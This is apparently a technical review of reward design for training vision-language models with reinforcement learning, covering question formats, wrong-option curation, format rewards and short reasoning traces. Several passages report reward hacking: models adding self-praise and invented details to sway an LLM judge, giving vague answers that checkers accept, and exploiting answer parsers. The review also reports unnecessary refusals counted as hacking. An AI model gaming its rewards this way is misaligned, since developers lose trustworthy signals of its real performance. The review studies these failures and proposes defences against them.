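Suppose ReVeL had turned the shopfront question into four true-or-false statements, one each for the ladder, the bicycle, the broom and the surfboard. Because the original question had one right option, exactly one statement would be true. A model that had learned this could mark one statement true at random and get the whole list right one time in four, the same as on the original question, rather than the one time in 16 it would get by guessing each statement separately. It could also still rule out the surfboard without looking at the photograph.

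Models don't start out marking exactly one statement true. When Liu and colleagues converted MMMU-Pro questions into lists of true-or-false statements, seven models marked more than one statement true in 63 to 86 percent of their wrong answers. Training can correct this without improving the model's vision. Marking two statements true never earns the reward, while marking one sometimes does, so GRPO will favour marking exactly one.

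This would show most on EMMA, since half of its rewritten questions are lists. The 3B model's open score on EMMA rose from 5.7 to 18.6 percent after training on rewritten data, its largest gain on any of the four benchmarks, while its multiple-choice score rose only from 27.4 to 29.8. If the lists have four statements each, marking one at random would score 12.6 percent on the whole benchmark, nearly as much as the 12.9-point gain in the open score. Without EMMA, the lead of the rewritten data over the mixture of multiple-choice and open questions shrinks from 6.2 to 3.6 points for the 3B model and from 4.5 to 3.8 for the 7B.

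The remaining lead could still come partly from layout, because Liu and colleagues used the same prompts to rewrite both the training questions and the benchmarks. The model therefore practised the answer forms it was later tested on. Elsewhere in the paper they used VisualSimpleQA, a benchmark that people wrote as open questions. A gain there would be much stronger evidence that rewriting teaches the model something beyond the layouts.

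A developer can repair the lists by varying the number of true statements. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Asking like Socrates* for satellite images, where the existing questions are mostly yes-or-no and therefore easy to guess. These datasets often have many questions about one image, so the researchers collected 10 to 15 question-and-answer pairs per image, made a random number of the answers false (changing "yes" to "no", or adding a few to a count) and asked the model which pairs match the image. The reward is the share of pairs the model judges correctly.

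Random guessing earns 0.5 on average under this rule, the same as on a single yes-or-no question, but luck matters less in any one response. With 12 pairs, a model that guesses at random gets ten or more right only about 2 percent of the time. Since the number of true pairs varies, the model has no fixed pattern to learn, though it could still gain reward by answering "yes" to kinds of question where that is the usual answer.

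During training, the average reward rose from about 0.62 to 0.84. This stage raised average accuracy on the satellite benchmark RSVQA from 69.5 to 75.2 percent. When Shao and colleagues scored the majority answer of five instead, accuracy was 72.0 percent before this stage and 78.3 percent after it. Both comparisons are with the same model before this stage, so the gains combine the effect of further training on satellite questions with any effect of the list format.

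### The case for keeping the options

Good wrong options are useful in training because they usually target a particular mistake, and a model that makes the mistake picks the wrong option and loses the reward. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* argues that deleting the options discards the work that went into writing them. Rewriting a question can also accidentally change its meaning. The paper's experiments, all text-only, used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B and varied the number and quality of the wrong options without changing the questions.

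To test the effect of the number of options, the researchers randomly deleted wrong options from ten-option MMLU-Pro questions to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained a model on each of the five versions, including the original, and tested each model on all five. The averages in the table cover all five tests.

| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test | Qwen, average |
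|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 63.1% | 77.6% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 48.6% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

Increasing the number of options in the training questions from four to ten barely changed the average score, although it cuts the expected reward from random guessing from 0.25 to 0.10. Having about as many options in the training questions as in the test questions mattered more. Qwen trained on two-option questions scored 8.9 points higher on two-option test questions than Qwen trained on ten-option questions, and 3.4 points lower on ten-option test questions.

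A learned preference for certain letters explains part of this. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the researchers had spread the right answers evenly over the ten letters. No other letter is ever right in two-option training, so the models learned to ignore the rest. A developer who doesn't know how many options the model will be given can train it on questions with different numbers of options. Training on equal shares of all five versions gave averages of 66.0 percent for Llama and 58.8 percent for Qwen, within half a point of the best single version for each.

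A developer whose questions have too few options can also have a model write more. When the researchers cut the training questions to two options and had the model being trained write eight new ones, Qwen's score on the ten-option test rose from 46.7 to 50.7 percent, slightly higher than with the original ten options. Llama's rose from 52.4 to 56.1 percent, but it reached 58.6 with the original options. For Llama, the quality of the options therefore mattered as well as their number.

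### Strong and weak wrong options

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* isolates the effect of wrong-option quality by keeping only one wrong option per question and varying how it is chosen. The paper defines a wrong option's strength as its share of the wrong answers when a model answers the original ten-option question eight times. If the model is wrong four times and picks the same wrong option in three of them, that option's strength is 0.75. Training used the resulting two-option questions, and testing used ten options.

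| Wrong option kept | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1% | 46.4% |

A blind guess is right half the time in every row, but the scores differ by up to seven points. Most of that difference comes from avoiding weak wrong options. Using the strongest wrong option instead of a random one added less than a point. Wrong options that the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to pick led to slightly lower scores than random ones, presumably because the smaller models make different mistakes.

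Weak options could hurt for two reasons. A model can eliminate them with poor reasoning, which the reward then reinforces. They also make questions too easy to learn from. With the weakest options, the share of questions the model answered correctly in every rollout rose quickly, and responses became shorter. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Replacing weak options step by step

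Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which the researchers built on these results, searches for stronger wrong options before training begins. Suppose the model answers the shopfront question eight times and is wrong three times, choosing the ladder twice and the broom once. It never chooses the surfboard, so the surfboard's strength is zero, and IDC asks a language model for a replacement, perhaps a scooter. The vision-language model then answers the question again with the new options, and the scooter stays if the model picks it at least once.

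Once every wrong option has some strength, IDC tries to replace the weakest one, accepting a candidate only if it is stronger. A separate check rejects candidates that mean the same as the right answer. After seven rounds, IDC keeps the version of the question with the most effective wrong options. If versions tie, it keeps the one that the model gets right least often.

The measure is noisy when the model is rarely wrong. If the model answers wrongly only once in eight attempts, the option it chose gets a strength of 1, while an option that attracts three of six wrong answers gets a strength of only 0.5. Selecting the version with the lowest success rate partly compensates for this.

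*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* applies IDC to MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and compares the resulting questions with the originals and with three short-answer versions. The figures are averages over five medical benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| All questions, options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
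| Only convertible questions, options removed | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper reports gains of about 3.2 points over the untrained models. Compared with training on the original questions, IDC added 1.7 points for Qwen and about 2.5 for Llama. Compared with the best conversion, it added 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama.

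Over three random seeds, IDC averages 42.55 and 51.83, with a spread of 0.24 for each. The same check lists averages of 39.33 and 48.59 for training on the original questions. These are well below the 40.89 and 49.45 reported for that training in the main results and nearly match the untrained models there, so the rows may be mislabeled. If they are, the repeated runs confirm IDC's gain over no training but not its gain over training on the original questions, although that gain of 1.7 points is still large compared with a spread of 0.24.

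On law questions, a 14-billion-parameter model also scored higher with IDC, reaching 71.1 percent compared with 68.3 percent when trained on the original questions, with three runs each. On medicine, the same model gained 1.2 points over training on the original questions when it wrote its own wrong options, so IDC doesn't need a stronger model to write them. IDC's seven rounds took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, while the training itself took 18 to 20 hours.

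The researchers also directly measured lucky answers, meaning right answers with flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled the answer and reasoning in 200 responses as right or wrong, and people checked its labels. Lucky answers made up 26 percent of responses without IDC and 11 percent with it. In a separate sample of 400, moving from two options to ten lowered the share from 24 to 10 percent, although training with more options hardly raised average accuracy.

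### Do the two sets of results conflict?

ReVeL's results favour removing the options and IDC's favour keeping them, but most of the disagreement comes from the kind of test used. Four of the five medical benchmarks in the IDC experiments are multiple choice. On multiple-choice tests, Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from rewriting for the 7B model, which scored 46.8 percent after training on rewritten questions and 47.8 percent after training on the originals. Rewriting clearly helped on open questions, which the IDC experiments hardly tested.

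The exception is PubMedQA, a medical benchmark with short answers. IDC was best there for Qwen, at 74.0 percent against 71.2 to 72.9 for the conversions. For Llama, IDC scored 77.6, slightly below the untrained model's 78.0 and up to 1.2 points below the conversions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* attributes this to Llama's sensitivity to format. One benchmark with mixed results doesn't settle whether better options help a model that will later answer in its own words. The conversions in that paper were also simpler than ReVeL's, with no true/false lists, and neither paper includes training with the other's method.

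The best evidence that multiple-choice training can help with open questions comes from work on text. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) took passages from textbooks, forums and programming problems, cut out several important steps and asked the model to pick the missing steps from a list. They added about 700,000 such questions to an existing training set for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points in mathematics and 3.5 in science, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 when training continued on the old data alone. Most of the benchmarks were not multiple choice. The old data, which includes questions with other kinds of answers, stayed in the mixture and may have protected the model from the loss that Liu and colleagues saw.

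Lu and colleagues also tried an open version, in which the model wrote the missing steps and a judge compared them with the originals. On more than 83 percent of the mathematics questions, the model failed in all 16 rollouts, mostly because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. Those questions would have given no accuracy signal, so for this model the multiple-choice options made most of the material usable.

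They also found that three options were too few, because the model eliminated options by looking for flaws in them. With nine options, the model answered over 70 percent of the questions correctly in some rollouts and incorrectly in others. This percentage measures how hard the questions were before training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the number of options had little effect on accuracy after training.

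### What harder options would need for images

IDC's loop could run on visual questions with few changes, but its safeguards would not be enough. Its check for duplicates compares each new option with the stored answer. This catches "thiamine" as a wrong option when the answer is "vitamin B1", and such duplicates turned up in 4.4 percent of the medical questions checked. But the check would miss an option that differs in meaning from the answer and is also true of the picture. If a plank also leans on the wall behind the bicycle, a generator without access to the photograph might propose "a plank". A model that interprets the pictures accurately would sometimes choose it, and IDC would count those choices as evidence of a strong wrong option and keep it, so the loop selects for this kind of error.

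A model that writes harder wrong options has to see the image, and something has to confirm that each new option is false. *VKnowU* (2025) includes a prompt that asks DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, to rate and improve the options of visual questions from the wording alone. A text-only model can remove options that are implausible given the wording, but it can't check whether a plausible option is also true of the image.

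*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) gives stricter rules for writing false statements about geometry diagrams. The false statement must name something that is really in the diagram, of the same kind as the true item and either close to it or similar in appearance. It may change only one detail, and a final step verifies that it is false. Under these rules, a good wrong option for the shopfront would be a ladder leaning on the wall to the left of the door. The picture does contain a ladder, and general knowledge doesn't rule the option out, so a model has to check which side of the door the ladder is on.

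The strength of the wrong options would also have to be measured both with and without the image. If the model picks the bicycle 60 percent of the time without the photograph, the wrong options are too implausible, however often the model picks them with it. A visual version of IDC could select the options that bring the no-image score closest to chance, provided a stronger model can still answer correctly with the image.

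Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming v2*, already do some of this. They generate questions that combine several regions of an image, and keep a question only if two models from different families agree on the answer. They then cover one region at a time with a grey box, and discard the question if the answer stays the same in more than one of these tests. After that, they add three wrong options in the same format as the answer, shuffle them, and drop questions that a small model always gets right. The region test can't show whether the options give the answer away, because it is run before the options are written, but testing the finished questions without the image would.

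Training on these questions raised Qwen3.5-4B's average over 25 benchmarks from 49.4 to 54.8 percent. There was no run with the same questions in short-answer form, so the result doesn't show which format works better. The experiment still missing for images would train three models on the same visual questions, one with the original options, one with options from a visual version of IDC and one with the questions rewritten by ReVeL. It would then test all three on multiple-choice questions, on open questions from another source and with the images removed.

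### What published recipes do

Developers of early training recipes were wary of multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two reasoning models from 2025, removed such questions or converted them to open ones. The developers of Nemotron-CrossThink converted the questions that can be answered without the options and removed the rest.

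More recent recipes are less uniform. Sarch and colleagues built a training set of 600,000 visual questions and left out datasets of yes-or-no and other two-way questions because they are easy to guess. They kept ordinary multiple choice and scored it by comparing letters. They scored other answers with whichever of ten rules fit, including rules for numbers, lists of synonyms, boxes drawn around objects and clicks on a screen. Using a general mathematics checker for everything gave an overall score of 51.8, compared with 57.2 for the separate rules. Most of that difference came from captions and instructions, which the mathematics checker can't score. On the other five kinds of task, the separate rules scored 0.5 to 4.0 points higher. Sarch and colleagues don't report a run with the two-way questions left in, so it's unclear whether excluding them helped. Wei and colleagues instead turned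 short-answer questions into multiple choice.

Open answers are open to a different form of reward gaming when a model judges them. In early runs of *Vero*, responses began to include self-praise, such as claims that the description met every requirement, and invented details, such as a 15-pixel gap between two fields in a screenshot. Some of this text was plainly aimed at the judge, a language model that scored responses from 1 to 10. Sarch and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that any self-evaluation earns the lowest score, and report that stricter instructions were enough to stop the problem. However, penalizing self-praise doesn't by itself help the judge check whether the gap is 15 pixels. Rewriting questions so that a rule can check the answers avoids this risk, which is a good reason to prefer ReVeL's numeric and keyword answers to its free-form ones.

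### Choosing a form for each question

A developer can decide question by question, using a few rollouts from the starting model. The cut-offs below are untested judgements.

1. If the model will only ever choose from fixed lists, keep multiple choice, use about as many options as those lists have and replace the weak ones.
2. If the question has a single short answer without its options, ask it openly and check the answer by rule. "What is leaning against the wall to the right of the door?" belongs here, with "bicycle" and "bike" as stored answers.
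3. If eight rollouts on the open version are all wrong, read a few. Right answers in unexpected words call for a better rule. Real failures call for the options back, with wrong ones that are present in the image or easily confused with what is there.
4. If the question depends on its options, keep it as multiple choice with stronger options. Use a true/false list only where the number of true statements can vary.
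5. If the question has two possible answers, combine it with others about the same image into such a list, or drop it.
6. If the answer needs a full sentence, use multiple choice unless the model has to learn to write such sentences. In that case, pay for a judge on a limited share of the data and read the highest-scoring responses regularly.

Whatever the form, run the no-image test on the finished question, since a model can guess the colour of a banana even without options.

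## Setting the format reward

The program can only score an answer it can find, whatever form the question takes, so most training runs reward the layout of a response as well as its accuracy. Models learn the layout easily, and GRPO's normalisation can give the format reward much more influence than its weight suggests.

### Why developers reward the layout

If the parser looks only between the answer tags, a right answer anywhere else counts as wrong. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) counted how often three vision-language models left those tags out. After supervised training on reasoning traces, the tags were missing from 2.3 to 4.8 percent of responses on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 0.6 to 2.5 percent on IconQA, which asks about diagrams. GRPO with a format reward brought the IconQA figures below 0.1 percent. On ScienceQA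 they were still 2.6 to 2.9 percent, and one model left the tags out slightly more often than before. The researchers did not run GRPO without the format reward, so the reward's own contribution is unknown.

Developers also want to see the model's reasoning. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for the format reward in *Reason-RFT*, but a check for tags also accepts a trace with no reasoning.

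### Common designs

Tan and colleagues add the format and accuracy rewards at equal weight, with one point for following the template exactly and up to one for the answer. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1 to put correctness first while keeping some incentive for readable answers. Perek and colleagues give partial credit for format, with 0.25 for each of the four tags in its proper place. *ARS-VLM* is stricter and gives the accuracy reward only when the layout is correct.

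Tan and colleagues added tags for a summary and an image caption to a template that already asked for reasoning and an answer. The task was to work out what had changed between two scenes. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the extra tags raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points on the three test sets. For a 2-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training on reasoning traces, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.2 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that the supervised model had already learned to describe the image, so the tags added little.

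### How normalisation cancels a small weight

A format weight of 0.1 looks too small to distract a model from getting the answer right. But suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and six of them have the required layout. With a format weight of w, six rollouts earn w and two earn nothing. The mean is 0.75w and the standard deviation is about 0.433w, so the advantages are

$$\frac{w-0.75w}{0.433w}\approx+0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.75w}{0.433w}\approx-1.73$$

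When every answer in a group is wrong, the format weight cancels out of the advantage. Six wrong answers that follow the required layout get the same positive advantage whether the weight is 0.1 or 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues list the same two advantage values for a group with six right answers and two wrong ones. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards the layout in the all-wrong group as hard as it pushes towards right answers in the other group.

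The effect of partial credit can disappear in the same way. If the two malformed rollouts lack only a closing tag, they earn 0.75w instead of 0, but their advantage is still −1.73. Partial credit makes a difference only when the rollouts in a group have three or more different scores, or when none of them has the complete layout yet.

Hard questions produce most of these groups. Eight blind guesses among four options are all wrong 10 percent of the time, but a model that solves an open question in 5 percent of its attempts fails all eight 66 percent of the time. Rewriting questions as open ones therefore makes the problem more common. The rollouts in a group must also differ in format, which still happens when the model has nearly mastered it. If 97 percent of rollouts are well formed, about 22 percent of groups contain at least one malformed rollout. When exactly one rollout is malformed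 and every answer is wrong, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65.

The positive advantage doesn't necessarily teach the model those wrong answers, because the updates to a wrong letter's probability cancel on average if the letter is equally common in well-formed and malformed rollouts. The model learns whatever correlates with a complete layout, which may include brevity, because a long reasoning trace is more likely to reach the token limit before the answer tags. In that case, training would discourage long reasoning on the questions that need it most.

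The same problem occurs in reverse when every answer in a group is right. If two of the eight rollouts are malformed but the parser can still read their answers, those two right answers each get an advantage of −1.73.

### Gating and separate normalisation

The simplest solution is to leave out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as Liu, Chen and colleagues do with a technique called dynamic sampling. In the remaining groups, a small format weight has a small effect. However, the model gets no format training from its hardest questions.

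*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developed for text-only models with several rewards, proposes normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. Adding the rewards first loses information, because different combinations can have the same total, as with rollout 5 in the shopfront group, which has the right answer but no think tags. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to image captioning, includes a proof of this loss.

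The table applies six designs to the shopfront group and to the all-wrong one.

| Design | Right, full layout | Right, no think tags | Wrong, full layout | Wrong, no tags | All-wrong group: full layout | All-wrong group: malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, equal weights | +1.13 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −1.89 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Added, 0.9 and 0.1 | +1.05 | +0.83 | −0.94 | −1.16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
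| Normalised separately, equal weights | +1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −2.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Normalised separately, 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.96 | +0.73 | −0.84 | −1.07 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy point only with full layout, no format point | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Format point only with right answer, equal weights | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Separate normalisation solves the problem only if the format weight is small and the program applies it after normalising. With equal weights, it makes the ranking in the shopfront group worse, because the right answer without think tags now ranks below wrong answers that follow the full layout. This happens because normalisation enlarges the penalty for the rarer failure, and only two rollouts failed the layout while four gave a wrong answer.

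GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which keeps the format signal from all-wrong groups small compared with the accuracy signal from other groups. But if nearly every group in the batch were all wrong, the rescaling would enlarge the format signal again. When every rollout in a group has the full layout, the format rewards are identical, so their standard deviation is zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO with images, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

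Skipping the division by the standard deviation also preserves a small format weight, but it can make the format signal too weak. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter text model learning to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
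|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The untrained model's 4.7 percent also shows the risk of giving the accuracy point only when the response follows the layout. If a model follows the layout 5 percent of the time and independently answers half the questions correctly, only 18 percent of groups of eight contain a rollout that earns any reward. Making the accuracy point conditional suits a model that has already learned the layout from supervised training.

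Giving the format point only when the answer is right avoids that slow start, because a right answer still earns some reward in any readable layout. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this kind of condition with a different easy reward, a point for keeping a mathematics solution under 4,000 tokens. Halving that point's weight hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model went over the limit. When the model could earn the point only with a right answer, its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO. However, the share of solutions over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent under GDPO. The condition is untested for a format reward, but a developer should expect more malformed responses on hard questions.

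### The format reward under three algorithms

In *OpenVLThinkerV2*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and GDPO with their own method, G²RPO, when training Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of visual tasks. G²RPO ranks the rewards and replaces each with the standard normal value at that rank, so an unusually high or low reward can't dominate the update. Tied rewards each get the average of the normal values for their ranks.

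Hu and colleagues expected GDPO to maintain the format best. On the validation set, GDPO had the highest format reward early on but later settled at a lower level, and G²RPO finished highest. Hu and colleagues plot these curves without giving the values, so the size of the difference is unclear. GDPO's accuracy reward also fell around step 240.

GDPO's advantage on text did not clearly carry over to visual benchmarks. It scored lower than GRPO on MathVision, a mathematics benchmark (49.7 versus 52.6 percent), but higher on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images (897 versus 875 points). On most of the other benchmarks, the two were within about a point of each other.

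All-wrong groups are still a problem with ranking. If the program ranks rollouts by the sum of their format and accuracy rewards, the six well-formed rollouts get +0.40 and the other two get −1.21 at any format weight, because changing the weight doesn't change the order. Hu and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.

### Models learn the format before the task

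Tan and colleagues gave the format and accuracy rewards equal weight when training Qwen2-VL models on counting, geometry and scene-change tasks. They trained some models by reinforcement learning alone and gave others supervised training on reasoning traces first. With reinforcement learning alone, the models' reasoning traces got shorter, then longer, and then levelled off. The traces were shortest at about the time the format reward first peaked and the accuracy reward began to rise quickly.

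They infer that the model simplifies its responses to learn the layout, then optimises for accuracy once it earns the format point, a pattern they call "greedy reward stratification". The timing fits this explanation, but the accuracy reward could also have shortened the traces. In the first 100 steps on the counting task, test accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered, and Tan and colleagues give an example of a question the model answered correctly until it had to write out its reasoning. If writing more made the model less accurate at that stage, the accuracy reward alone would favour short traces. A run without the format reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

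Shorter traces and a quickly rising total reward in the first training steps are therefore not evidence that the model is getting better at the task.

### Paying for format alone

Yao, Wang and colleagues ran a more extreme test in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on questions about charts and rewarded only the format of its responses. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. Accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of reward gained, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that also checked the answer. A separate judge's ratings of the responses fell during training.

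This result is hardly surprising, because the reward didn't depend on whether the answers were right, but it is a useful baseline for what a model can learn from the format reward alone. The paper's appendix does not define this reward, so we can't tell from the experiment which layout rule the model learned or whether accuracy rose slightly because the answers became easier to read.

Most of the study concerns a different task, in which models with 2 to 32 billion parameters must answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Given the image, the question, a risk label and a reference response, Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether the trained model's response was reward hacking, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic reply. No large-scale human check supports these judgments, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the models it assessed.

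Yao and colleagues compared three rewards. The simplest scored only whether the model refused, given the risk label. The second also rewarded words shared with a reference response. The third also checked for visual evidence by comparing keywords in the response with a list of about 19 things visible in the image. This reward rose when the response mentioned more of them and fell when it used content words found in neither the list nor the reference.

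| Model size | Hacking, refusal only | Hacking, with reference words | Hacking, with visual keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The visual keywords made hacking more common at every model size. A model can earn this part of the reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question, and the first few names add the most. Under the paper's formula, naming one of the 19 listed items earns about 0.17, and naming all 19 earns 0.75. With 320 test questions, a difference of two or three points at one size could be chance, but that is less likely because hacking increased at all four sizes.

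On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with the large judge, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. But the comparison changed both the task and the checker, and the same model served as the judge in training and evaluation. The result is stronger evidence for avoiding keyword checks than for using a judge.

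They also ran a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and usually deducted a point for anything else. GRPO led to less hacking than RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. Across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, the judge classified 48 to 53 percent of responses as hacking under GRPO and 67 to 68 percent under RLOO.

### Answers that fool the extraction step

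A format reward is only useful if the program extracts the right answer from the layout. The documented cases of models exploiting this step involve checkers that are language models. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models, describes pilot runs in which the model learned to give vague answers after more than 500 training iterations. When asked to count something, it replied "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the checker accepted it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a text-only mathematics model earned reward from a fine-tuned checker by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or long, meaningless text.

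Responses with several answers need an explicit rule. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for xVerify, a small model that checks answers. The instructions tell xVerify to judge the final answer when later answers modify earlier ones, and to mark an unclear final answer as incorrect.

A parser made of fixed rules could also pay for several answers, although there seems to be no documented training run in which a model exploited this. If the parser accepts any response that contains the stored letter, naming two of four options doubles a blind guesser's income from 0.25 to 0.50, and naming all four earns the full point every time. Parsers can also reject right answers, as QBench-Video's official scorer did with letters in brackets. A developer can check for both kinds of fault before training by giving the parser responses like these for the shopfront question, where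 B is the bicycle and A is the ladder:

| Test response | Correct treatment | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "B or D" between the answer tags | Wrong | The parser accepts any matching letter |
| Two pairs of answer tags, containing A and B | Wrong | The parser searches every pair for a match |
| "The answer could be B" in the trace, and no final answer | Wrong | The parser takes an answer from the reasoning |
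| "A bicycle" between the answer tags | Right, or unreadable if the run accepts only letters | The parser reads the article as option A |
| "(B)" between the answer tags | Right | The parser is too strict |

The fourth fault could distort training considerably. A model could earn the accuracy point on every question whose stored answer is A by beginning its answer with the word "A".

### What to log and when to remove the format reward

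The total reward can rise because of format alone, so a developer should plot the format and accuracy rewards separately. It also helps to log how many groups contain only wrong answers but have responses that differ in layout, and how long the malformed responses are. If most malformed responses reached the token limit, raising it may help more than changing the format reward's weight.

The log should include the share of responses without answer tags and the share that needed a fallback parser. Otherwise, better formatting can look like better reasoning. Perek and colleagues compared two GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that started from different kinds of supervised training. The better run scored 0.7 points higher on ScienceQA, but its rate of missing answer tags was also 1.6 points lower, which could explain the whole difference. Scoring the same responses with both a strict and a lenient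 parser would show how much of a gain comes from formatting.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o as a judge to catch exploits that the reward doesn't show, scoring responses to 1,000 sampled training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores and the training reward diverged after about 450 iterations, when the model had begun to fool the checker. Yao and colleagues suggest a more specific measure. Among the responses that the reward scores above the starting model's, they calculate the share that the judge considers hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all responses, the reward is favouring the wrong behaviour.

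No published comparison shows when to remove the format reward. One reasonable but untested plan is to keep a small format reward until about 99 percent of rollouts have the full layout on every type of task, then drop it and give the accuracy reward only to responses with that layout. By then, right answers would rarely lose credit because of their layout, and wrong answers could no longer earn anything for it. Checking each type of task separately matters because the average can be high even when one type lags behind, as ScienceQA did in Perek and colleagues' runs. If the share of well-formed responses later falls, the developer can restore the format reward and leave out groups in which every answer is wrong.

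## Short and templated reasoning, and what length rewards do

Once a model has learned the layout, the format reward no longer affects what it writes between the think tags. In several visual training runs, traces shrank to a sentence or two while accuracy rose. Some developers considered this a failure and rewarded longer traces. A short trace does no harm if the question only requires looking at the image, and developers can check whether it does before changing the reward.

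### One generic sentence and an answer

Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2-VL-2B on questions about the position, depth and number of objects in synthetic scenes. The first, called VisualThinker-R1-Zero, started from the base model. Its traces grew longer during training, and it sometimes reconsidered an earlier judgement. The second started from the instruct version, which had already undergone supervised training to follow instructions. Its responses shortened sharply early in training and stayed short. They typically consisted of a generic plan, such as measuring the distance to the box and the desk, followed by the answer.

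The table gives the accuracy of both versions on CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about real photographs.

| Model | Counting | Relations | Depth | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained | 54.7% | 22.5% | 0.2% | 31.7% | 31.4% |
| Base after GRPO (long traces) | 59.6% | 66.8% | 54.2% | 56.7% | 59.5% |
| Instruct, untrained | 45.4% | 68.9% | 58.7% | 51.7% | 55.6% |
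| Instruct after GRPO (generic traces) | 69.5% | 61.8% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 66.0% |

The model with generic traces finished 6.5 points ahead of the one with long traces. On depth questions, where guessing between two objects is right half the time, the long traces brought the base model to only 54.2 percent. The model's 28-point overall gain also overstates what it learned about space. Before training, it scored far below chance on depth and often wrote HTML code, so much of the gain must have come from learning to give a readable answer.

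Zhou and colleagues also report that the instruct model did even better when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning. They then froze either the model's image-processing part or its language-processing part. Accuracy was 68.3 percent with the image part frozen and 65.4 percent with the language part frozen, compared with 63.6 percent when they trained everything. The traces stayed short and generic in all three runs. The ordinary run in the earlier comparison reached 66.0 percent, so differences of two or three points between single runs may be chance.

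Once a model opens every rollout with the same templated sentence, GRPO has no good way to remove it, because the updates that raise and lower the sentence's probability cancel out. A better trace could replace the template only if it appeared in some rollouts and led to right answers more often. *VisualThinker*, a later version of the paper, describes the instruct model's traces as both trivial and low in diversity. It also reports 70.6 percent on CV-Bench after training the model on a small amount of "cold-start" data before reinforcement learning.

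### Describing the image first

*Visionary-R1* treats short traces as a cause of poor transfer to new questions. When its researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with plain GRPO, the model learned to answer easy training questions after a short, uninformative trace. It then wrote equally empty traces for harder test questions. Training on the full 272,600 questions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on MathVista, 1.2 on MathVision and 1.9 on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image. On MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities, accuracy fell from 82.1 to 78.6 percent. (*Visionary-R1* gives this loss as 1.5 points in the text, but the scores in its table differ by 3.5.)

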